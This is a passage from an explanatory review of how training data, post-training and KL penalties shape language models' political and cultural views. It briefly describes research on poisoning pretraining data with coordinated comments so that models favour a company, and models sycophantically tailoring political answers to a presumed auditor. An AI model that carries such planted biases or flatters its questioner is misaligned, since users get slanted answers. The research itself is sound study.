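Defenders of the surveys can reply that random instability would make a model's answers unlike everyone's, and would be unlikely to keep placing different models near rich Western countries. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and found no systematic pattern in the effect of any of them. But consistent habits, such as choosing middle options, could still happen to make a model's answers resemble those of a moderate country. The Meta study helps address this because it found a similar lean in free-form replies.

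Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) also avoided questionnaires in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how positive each description was. The results differed by the language of the prompt and the region where the model was made, so the models' evaluations vary even when they aren't forced to choose an answer.

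The broad lean of these models towards secular, self-expression values is therefore reasonably well supported, at least in English. Finer claims, such as that a model is closer to Finland than to Sweden, are not well supported, and neither are conclusions drawn from a single answer to a single question. Khan and colleagues themselves say that their results do not make surveys of cultural values fundamentally invalid.

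### Where the lean comes from

Almost all of these models had been through post-training. Tao and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and the assistants tested in 2026 had all received far more of this kind of training. A survey of a finished model therefore measures the combined effect of its corpus, its raters, its developers' written principles and the prompt.

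Durmus and colleagues describe such a mixture. Their model's pretraining text was mostly English, and most of the people who rated its responses were North American, but the principles used in its post-training encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. They found that the amount of training on human ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The raters and the corpus probably leaned the same way, so more training on ratings need not have changed the result, and the finding is only weak evidence that the model's lean came from the corpus.

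Others have offered explanations without testing them. Atari and colleagues think the corpus is the most likely source. Tao and colleagues mention the corpus, the English prompts and the values of OpenAI's American developers. They also suggest that human feedback may explain why GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular than GPT-3.

Evidence from models without post-training is less striking. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes work by Arora and colleagues, who probed pretrained models for values and found some differences between cultures, but these matched human survey results only weakly. To find the source of the lean, researchers need to either question the same model before and after post-training, as Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did with American opinion polls in 2023, or change the corpus while keeping the rest of training fixed.

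## Do a model's political stances match its training documents?

For the few models with public training data, researchers can look for the source of a political lean by classifying the documents and checking whether the model takes the same side. Tanise Ceron and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised in 2026). They found that both the documents and the models lean left, and that their stances match closely across eight policy issues. This match is weaker evidence about where models' politics come from than it first appears.

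### How far the documents lean

Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled documents from Olmo 3's pretraining, midtraining, SFT and DPO data. They also sampled RefinedWeb, which was used to train the Falcon models, and the Pile, an older open corpus used to train the Pythia models. The samples are a tiny fraction of each corpus but seem large enough. In a check on the pretraining data of Olmo 2, the previous generation, doubling the sample from 100,000 to 200,000 documents changed the left-leaning share only from 4.1% to 4.3% and the right-leaning share from 1.5% to 1.6%.

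Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model chose neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one chose left and the other chose right, it got Gemma 4's label. The pretraining data had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the post-training data had between 4.5 and 6.3.

In the analysis of Olmo 2, about 94% of pretraining documents and 98% of SFT examples were politically neutral. Post-training data therefore has a smaller share of political content, partly because so much of the data teaches skills, but the political content it does have is more one-sided.

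When nearly all documents are neutral, small classification errors can greatly distort the measured political lean. Suppose a corpus is 98% neutral, 1% left and 1% right, and a classifier correctly labels every political document but mislabels 2% of the neutral ones as left and 1% as right. This balanced corpus would appear to lean left by about 3 to 2. An earlier version of the study used other classifiers, the best of which correctly labelled about three-quarters of 900 news articles. That version found ratios from 2.3 to 12, so the size of the lean depends on the classifier and the data, though the direction stayed the same.

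Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that does not rely on a model reading the documents. They picked out pages from news outlets with a known leaning. In three pretraining datasets, 80–86% of these pages came from left-leaning outlets, but most outlets on their list lean left. In the earlier version, correcting for this lowered the left's share to 59–65%, or about 1.5 to 1.9 left-leaning pages for each right-leaning one, which is fairly close to the classifier's result.

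Left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data mostly cover the same topics, sharing 16 of their 20 most common. Gender, racism and gay rights appear only on the left's list, while Christianity, taxes and net neutrality appear only on the right's. In the post-training data, several of the main topics feature words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "harmful". Some of the left lean there may come from refusals of offensive requests, which a classifier could label left-leaning even though they take no position on any policy.

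### Measuring stances on eight issues

A general leaning is too vague to compare with a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues also classified whether each document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. They tested two classifiers on 200 documents that people had labelled, measuring precision (the share of a classifier's labels that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that it found). Qwen3.6-27B had an average precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.88, and GPT-5.4-mini had 0.78 and 0.84. Both had their lowest precision, 0.69, on law and order.

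The stance of a dataset on an issue is:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The stance score runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour) and excludes neutral documents. The table gives the scores for Olmo 2's data, calculated from the study's document counts.

| Policy issue | Pretraining | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
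| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Expanded social welfare | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |

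The study counts support as left-wing on the first four issues and right-wing on the other four, so all three datasets lean left on all eight issues. Some of these figures are based on little text; only 73 of the sampled SFT examples contained a stance on financial policy. The results also depend on the classifier, since the earlier version of the study found that pretraining documents leaned against an open foreign policy.

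To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help people in seven European countries find a party that suits them. One statement is a proposal for free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each statement came in six versions, including a negation and a reversal of its meaning, and each version came with 12 different instructions. The models answered each of these 72 prompts 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement.

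A model's score on a statement is its agreements minus its disagreements, divided by their total. When combining the statements on an issue, the researchers gave more weight to those the model answered consistently. If it scored 0.9 on one pro-welfare statement and −0.1 on another, the plain average would be 0.4, but the weighted stance is 0.8:

(0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

Using so many wordings reduces the risk that one odd phrasing decides the result, but who seems to be asking can still influence the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave standard political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the stated identity of the person asking. Across 30,990 responses, the models partly adapted their answers to the views they inferred the questioner held. A post-trained model's stance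 may therefore depend in part on its guess about who writes political quizzes.

### What lies behind a correlation of 0.88

The models' stances and those in their training data had an average correlation of 0.88 across the eight issues. For Pythia, the correlation was not statistically significant. Base models often gave contradictory answers when the wording changed, so their stances were weak and noisy.

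Eight issues are very few. If they were a random sample of political issues, a correlation of 0.88 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98. They also split into left-wing and right-wing policies, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve. A program that had never seen any text but took the left-wing side of every issue with equal force would score 1 on the first four rows of the table and −1 on the rest, and its correlation with the pretraining column would be 0.93. The test can distinguish a left-leaning model from a right-leaning one, but a high correlation is weak evidence that the model learned its particular mix of views from its particular corpus.

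The four pretraining datasets all lean the same way, so comparing corpora doesn't help much. Their stances had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that matches its own corpus will match the others almost as well. This similarity suggests that the choice of filters makes little difference to a corpus's political direction. But the strength of the lean varied significantly on some issues, especially economic and foreign policy, and the study did not include an unfiltered crawl.

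The obvious explanation for the match is that models learn their stances from the documents. Learning to predict text would produce such a match, and the left-leaning base models had not yet been through post-training. But in the finished assistants, raters and developers who share the corpus's politics could produce the same pattern. Language models also classified the documents, and if they misread them as closer to their own politics, the match would look stronger than it is. To establish cause, researchers have to change the documents. *State media control influences large language models*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes such an experiment with Chinese state-controlled news.

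Among the models in the main analysis, only Olmo 3 allows a comparison of data and stances at every stage. Olmo 2 followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.88 between the stances of the base model and those in its main pretraining corpus, and 0.93 between the stances of the model after DPO and those in its DPO data. The base model's stances already leaned in the same direction and appeared stronger after post-training, but the study doesn't establish whether post-training strengthened the lean or only made the answers more consistent. Other research links biases to different stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) traces much of one kind of bias in Olmo 3 to pretraining, while *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) finds that geopolitical bias arises in post-training.

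### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used narrower questions and also compared models with people. It covered 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting rights. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had answered a survey question on whether they agreed with the Court. The researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each. They then searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case or the names of the parties, and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5.

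Two versions of the original OLMo, the only models tested against their exact training corpus, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with that corpus, Dolma. Neither had a significant correlation with the survey respondents, whether Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. The correlations with Dolma correspond to about 32% and 40% of the variation between cases and are well below the 0.88 found across eight broad issues. The gap is not surprising, since each broad issue averages over many statements and documents, which hides disagreements on specifics. The 32 separate questions are a harder test, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how closely a model follows its documents.

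The match was again not specific to a model's own corpus. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and two similar corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. The six included GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, and Llama 3 70B, which also rated the documents and so helped to produce both sides of its comparison. Llama's correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, and the difference was not statistically significant. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora.

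Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in one post-training dataset, and only 10 in the other. Their search of the pretraining corpora also left out documents longer than about 4,000 words, which probably excluded many court opinions and law review articles.

A later paper, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), uses far more cases. It now covers 32 models and 1,749 cases decided between 2006 and 2026. It places the models on the same ideological scale as 15 justices, which gives a better measure of the models' legal politics. But it compares the models with judges rather than training documents, so it can't help explain where those politics came from.

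### What a document count measures

Whether a ratio of 2 to 1 means that left-wing views are over-represented in training data depends on what the public thinks, which Ceron and colleagues did not measure. If two-thirds of people favoured more environmental protection, a corpus with the same balance would represent them well on that issue. The labels also depend on place, since support for public healthcare marks someone as left-wing in the United States much more than in most of Europe.

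Xu and colleagues compared training documents with survey responses and found that the two can differ widely. About 79% of respondents agreed with the Court that states may execute people by lethal injection, but the documents in Dolma were rated 2.25 on average, on the side of opposition. One likely reason is that people write about lethal injection when a prisoner challenges it or an execution goes wrong, while those who accept the practice have less reason to mention it.

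A document also doesn't show what its author believes, since lawyers write briefs for clients and speechwriters write for politicians. The count also depends on how much each person writes and what developers keep, and it doesn't account for the length of each document.

Post-training data may have no human author. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 32B to write the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones. Any political lean in those responses came from the Qwen models, whose training data is not public.

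## What happens when a model learns from different authors?

The match Ceron and colleagues found between documents and stances can't show that the documents caused the stances. To test this, researchers have further trained existing models on text from a chosen source, and have trained new models on text from another century.

The most extensive work of the first kind is the CSMaP study of state media, which Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. The first five of its six parts are about China, where the government scripts some of the news and controls much of the rest. The last part compares 37 other countries.

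### The state as an author

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles that human readers would generally suspect copying.

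About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio is 12 to 1 in a fairer comparison that also counts text other sites share with Wikipedia. The Chinese government has much more weight on political topics than it does overall. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword.

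Companies don't publish their training data, so the second part tested whether commercial models had memorised such text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the second. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the text or copies of it, but it doesn't show how much of it they were trained on or whether it affected their answers.

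### Adding text from chosen authors

In the third part, an experiment, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on government-scripted news, another on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched for topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary web pages. All versions then had the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare their answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

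After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but to a lesser degree. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

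The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is especially informative because both sets are in Chinese and cover similar events, so they differ mainly in who chose the words. However, the effect in a commercial model could be much smaller, because Llama 2 saw the new documents at the end of its pretraining and networks tend to retain recent material better. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

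Shangbin Feng and colleagues had done something similar with American politics in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news outlets and Reddit, then gave them the Political Compass Test. The models generally moved towards the politics of their new text, though most of the shifts were small given how sensitive the test is to wording. The new text also affected performance on practical tasks such as detecting hate speech. Models trained on left-wing text tended to be better at detecting it when the targets were Black or gay people, and those trained on right-wing text when the targets were men or white people.

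### Chinese, English and 37 other countries

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the state-coordinated text in its corpus, so Waight and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of that text's influence. If the text influences a model, the model should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth part, they put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared the answers in pairs, with one of each pair translated to hide its original language. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, on 191 questions that were not about China. In a second version, language models judged the answers and chose the one to the Chinese prompt 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.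 The larger models showed a larger difference.

The fifth part used about 950 questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had asked on ChatGPT or Chinese question-and-answer sites. The same difference appeared in every model.

Chinese text might be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to the state, such as patriotism. The sixth part addresses this by looking at other countries. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that local media probably supply much of the text about local politics. They asked four models almost 5,000 questions in both English and the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages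 were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead.

Press freedom varies with wealth and what people dare to write, among other things, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of state media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of the six parts of their study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains all six together. That seems reasonable, mainly because the experiment with Llama 2 shows that the mechanism can work.

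Most of the models in the paper are now old, but the team has repeated three of the tests on newer ones for CSMaP's companion site. Across 38 countries, press freedom correlated at −0.89 with how much the local language favoured the government. Every newer model was still more positive about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed many more of the state-coordinated phrases. This doesn't necessarily mean their corpora contain a larger share of state media, since larger models generally memorise more.

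The difference between languages is small compared with one between developers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o did on 99% of the questions. Its corpus, its post-training and Chinese regulation could all have contributed.

These results can be consistent with the surveys in which asking a question in another language did not reliably bring a model closer to that language's speakers, because what a government publishes is a poor guide to what its citizens think. A model asked in Chinese could move towards the official line without moving closer to Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey. State-coordinated text also probably carries much less weight in what a model learns about family or religion than in what it learns about political leaders.

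### Models trained on old books and newspapers

Training an existing model on more text adds authors without removing the original ones. A vintage model learns only from text written before a chosen date, so nearly all its authors differ from those of a modern model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb's web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

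On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language and number tasks.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well both models represent the past. It used 866 questions with answers from texts published between 1831 and 1930, and checked whether a model gave the genuine answer a higher probability than several wrong ones.

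| Task | talkie | Web-trained twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in period text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Answering as a specified kind of writer | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Some of the wrong answers come from other people of the period. For example, in a question about how an Indian nationalist historian judged the British politician Thomas Macaulay's role in Indian education, one wrong answer comes from a colonial government report. So the test partly measures whether a model can tell historical points of view apart. The results are strong evidence that changing the authors changes the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, but the test does not measure the opinions either model expresses by default.

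*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives an example of how a model combines its authors. Kocur trained three small models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish text published between 1800 and 1918. Printers at the time spelled a common group of word endings with either "-cya" or "-cja", depending on the periodical. Later rules made "-cja" standard. In a sample of text held out of training, 33% of these endings were "-cja". The largest model, with 349 million parameters, used "-cja" 27% of the time after neutral prompts, compared with 96% and 99% for two modern Polish models.

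The margins of error are wide, but the vintage model seems to have learned roughly how common each spelling was, rather than always using the more common one. When Kocur put four passages that used only "-cya" before the prompt, the model's share of "-cja" fell to 3%. The formula for authors' weights predicts this kind of change, because the passages make it much more likely that the next words come from someone who writes "-cya". Opinions could behave the same way, though they are much harder to count than spellings.

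### Moral judgments and prejudice

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared the moral judgments of talkie and GPT-5.5 as part of an experiment on how people today view the past. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. They sampled each model's verdict 25 times and generally used the side it took most often. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics.

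The researchers deliberately chose contested topics, such as contraception, interracial marriage and same-sex relations, so the result doesn't estimate how often the two models would disagree in general. They took four of the twelve topics from a list of questions on which American opinion had changed especially strongly since the 1970s. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so they made it choose one. The two models differ in size and post-training as well as in whose writing they learned from. Yakura and colleagues point out that talkie's web-trained twin would be a closer comparison.

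It is also unclear how well talkie represents opinion in its own period. No polls on these topics exist from before 1931. Talkie's answers matched the oldest available polls, from the mid-1930s to the 1960s, on five of eight questions, but coin tosses would do at least as well 36% of the time.

Kocur measured prejudice by giving the largest Polish model 2,577 openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The model mentioned such a group in 320 continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced under a written definition. If the same proportion applied to all 320, about 1.2% of the 2,577 continuations would be prejudiced, but 32 is far too small a sample for a reliable figure.

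Kocur also had five modern language models apply the definition to 301 continuations from an earlier version of the test. The share judged prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, so the result depends heavily on which model is the judge. Because the test covered only the vintage models, it can't show whether authors from before 1918 made the models more prejudiced than modern Polish authors would have.

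### Leaks, scanning errors and modern judges

Vintage models still learn from some modern authors, because old books can have new introductions and library catalogues contain wrong dates. One such model, talkie, can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In the Polish corpus, Kocur found that at least 0.04% of the text, and perhaps up to 0.38%, was written after 1918, mostly as later translations.

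Scanning also introduces errors that make old texts harder to learn from. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on machine-read scans of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and gave up on nine because columns had run together or text was missing. Some of the difference between talkie and its twin must therefore come from garbled text rather than from what the authors wrote.

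The chat version of talkie also learned from 2026 AI models. Its developers began post-training with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its responses and Claude Opus 4.6 to produce practice conversations with it. A smaller version tended to answer in lists after this training. If the chat version seems surprisingly tolerant for 1930, Claude could be the reason, so the base model is a better guide to the pretraining authors.

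Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter about this in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913. Each answer in its post-training data uses only words from a historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". The base model assigned lower probabilities to events the further they fell after 1913, while a modern model showed little change over time. However, modern models helped write the instructions and choose the examples.

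Old texts also come from a selective group of writers. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from one collection of books digitised from Harvard's library. Almost four-fifths of the Polish text comes from a single library in Kraków, and most of its documents are issues of periodicals. People who could not write, could not get published or whose work libraries did not collect have almost no weight. A vintage model therefore can't represent what everyone thought in 1913, just as a model trained on the web can't represent everyone today.

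### Why volume rewards coordination

Next-token prediction counts text rather than people, which gives an advantage to anyone who can get the same message published many times. Suppose 1,000 people each write one page about a policy, and 300 of them support it. A ministry then sends out an article in favour, and 500 newspapers print edited versions of the same length. If every author counted once, support would be 30%, because the ministry is only one author. Counted by text, it is 53%:

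(300 + 500) ÷ (1,000 + 500) = 0.53

Deduplication helps, but it can miss versions that editors have changed. If it removes half of them, support is still 44%. If censors also delete half of the critical pages, it rises to 61%:

(300 + 250) ÷ (300 + 250 + 350) = 0.61

Repeated wording gives the newspapers a further advantage at low temperatures, because they all use the same phrases, while the probability of criticizing the policy is divided among hundreds of phrasings.

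Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a great deal, use consistent phrases and write in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. They add that state media often remain free to read, while many independent newspapers have paywalls or are trying to keep AI companies from using their articles. Coordination can also be harmless or useful. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models too.

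Private groups could exploit the same weighting. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated someone posting the same views in comment sections across the web. They estimated that such comments could survive crawling and filtering in about 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. When the researchers added tiny amounts of text favouring one company over a competitor to the corpora of small models, the models came to favour that company. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15%.

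Developers can try to remove coordinated text, as TildeOpen's developers do with Russian state propaganda. But blocking official websites would miss most of it, because only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site.

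## Does penalising drift from the starting model preserve the corpus?

Models that learn from different authors give different answers, but post-training could erase those differences before anyone uses the model. The KL penalty could help preserve them by keeping the model close to an earlier version, the reference model, which may have learned its authors' views. In theory, the penalty preserves those views wherever competing answers earn the same reward, but in practice the reference model is usually not the base model, and many recent recipes omit the penalty.

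### Measuring drift

The same Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that measures how far a model's probabilities are from its corpus's frequencies can also compare two models. For a given prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model in training gives to a response *y*, and let *q*(*y*) be the reference model's probability for the same response. Then:

KL(*p*, *q*) = sum over all responses *y* of *p*(*y*) × ln(*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*))

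This is the average of the logarithm of *p* ÷ *q*, with each response weighted by how often the model in training gives it.

Suppose the reference model is the earlier base model, which answers yes to a question 30% of the time, the share of its authors who say yes, weighted by how much they wrote. A model that answers yes 54% of the time has a divergence of 0.12 from it, and a model that always answers yes has a divergence of 1.20. The divergence is finite in the second case even though the majority answer, no, has disappeared. But if the model in training ever gives a response that the reference model never gives, the divergence is infinite. The penalty therefore discourages new answers much more strongly than it discourages the loss of old ones.

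### The trade-off between reward and drift

In reinforcement learning with this penalty, the training software looks for the probabilities that maximise:

average reward − *β* × KL(*p*, *q*)

The developer chooses *β* (beta), which sets how heavily drift is penalised. Suppose yes earns a reward of 1, no earns 0 and *β* is 1. A model that continues to answer yes 30% of the time scores 0.30. One that always answers yes scores 1 − 1.20 = −0.20. The best possible score is 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42, for a model that answers yes 54% of the time.

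In general, if *r*(*y*) is the reward for a response, the best probabilities are:

*t*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) ÷ *Z*

Here *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the solution, rearrange it to give the reward:

*r*(*y*) = *β* ln(*t*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*

Substituting this into the objective gives *β* ln *Z* − *β* KL(*p*, *t*). The first term does not depend on *p*, and the second is highest when *p* equals *t*, where the divergence is zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof and notes that the result was already known in research on control.

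For a yes-or-no question, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of yes by e^(reward advantage ÷ *β*).

| *β* | Yes starts at 30%, reward advantage of 1 | Yes starts at 1%, reward advantage of 1 | Yes starts at 30%, equal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 1.1% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 30% |

As *β* falls, the answer goes from staying close to the reference model's to depending almost entirely on the reward. If both answers earn the same reward, though, the share of yes stays at 30% whatever *β* is. Raters and developers have no view on most of the things a model might write about, and on those matters the formula preserves the proportions learned from the corpus. It also favours views that were already common. Raising yes from 1% to 50% takes a reward advantage more than five times as large as raising it from 30% to 50%.

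### The reference model as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior probabilities by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to understand the penalty. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and the trained model approximates the updated probabilities.

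Korbak and colleagues contrast this with training that maximises reward alone. If one response has the highest reward, the ideal model gives only that response, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly and the second-best response is almost as good. They call this distribution collapse, and cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which training for reward made text less fluent and less varied.

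The Bayesian reading also helps explain how a reward for one thing can change another. Suppose raters reward politeness and don't care how the model answers the question. But half of the reference model's yes answers are polite, and only a quarter of its no answers are. If the reward is strong enough to eliminate rude responses, the share of yes rises from 30% to 46%:

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.46

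The raters have changed the model's stance without meaning to, because manners and opinions were correlated in the text. An opinion keeps its share of the model's output only if responses expressing it receive the same rewards as the others.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers usually stop earlier. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in how reward and divergence grow together during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a set level.

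### The same term in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no explicit penalty, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective. The paper starts with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of raters in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' rewards. If one response's reward is higher by 1, 73% of raters prefer it.

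They then replaced each reward with the rearranged formula above, *β* ln(*t*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)) + *β* ln *Z*. The *Z* terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, this gives a penalty that the software can compute directly:

loss = −ln σ(*β* ln(*p*(A) ÷ *q*(A)) − *β* ln(*p*(B) ÷ *q*(B)))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Since *q* appears in both ratios, DPO teaches the model how far to move from the reference model's probabilities, not to match the raters' probabilities. If 73% of raters prefer yes, *β* is 1 and the reference model gives yes a 30% probability, ideal DPO training ends at 54%, as reinforcement learning does. However, the loss covers only the responses in the preference data, so it doesn't directly limit drift in other responses.

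### When raters and the corpus disagree

In that example, 73% of raters prefer yes, but the model answers yes only 54% of the time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat this gap as a bias that the trained model inherits from the reference model through the penalty. Even a perfect reward model would not remove it. When *β* is 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the reference model gave both answers equal probability. The paper also shows that replacing KL with other common divergences doesn't help.

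Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. In the table, a view that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7% with a *β* of 1, although 73% of raters prefer it. To see whether starting points this lopsided occur in practice, they generated pairs of responses with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models often assigned one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. This difference may have little to do with opinions. A response's probability shrinks with every token, so a short response can be far more probable than a long one that takes the same side. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the cause.

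Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of a response's own probability. The best probabilities are then proportional to e^*r*(*y*) and no longer depend on the reference model, which gives 73% in the example. With this bonus alone, OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest, so their remedy still relies on the reference model to define natural language.

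This version reduced the divergence between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. It also more than doubled Llama's average response length, from 108 to 254 tokens. The reward model has its own biases, so the lower divergence doesn't show that the models came closer to what people want.

It's also unclear that developers should want a match. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but shouldn't repeat in half of its answers. On questions of value, the "bias" that Xiao and colleagues describe means that the corpus authors' views survive where the raters' views differ. Raters are a small and unusual group too. According to Korbak and colleagues, most studies of this kind of training had recruited them only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia.

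### Which model is the reference?

In the standard recipe, the reference model is the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not the base model assumed so far. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model whenever they have one. Otherwise, they train a model on the responses that raters preferred and use that. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for materials science, also measures drift from the SFT model, mainly to protect the model's command of language and format.

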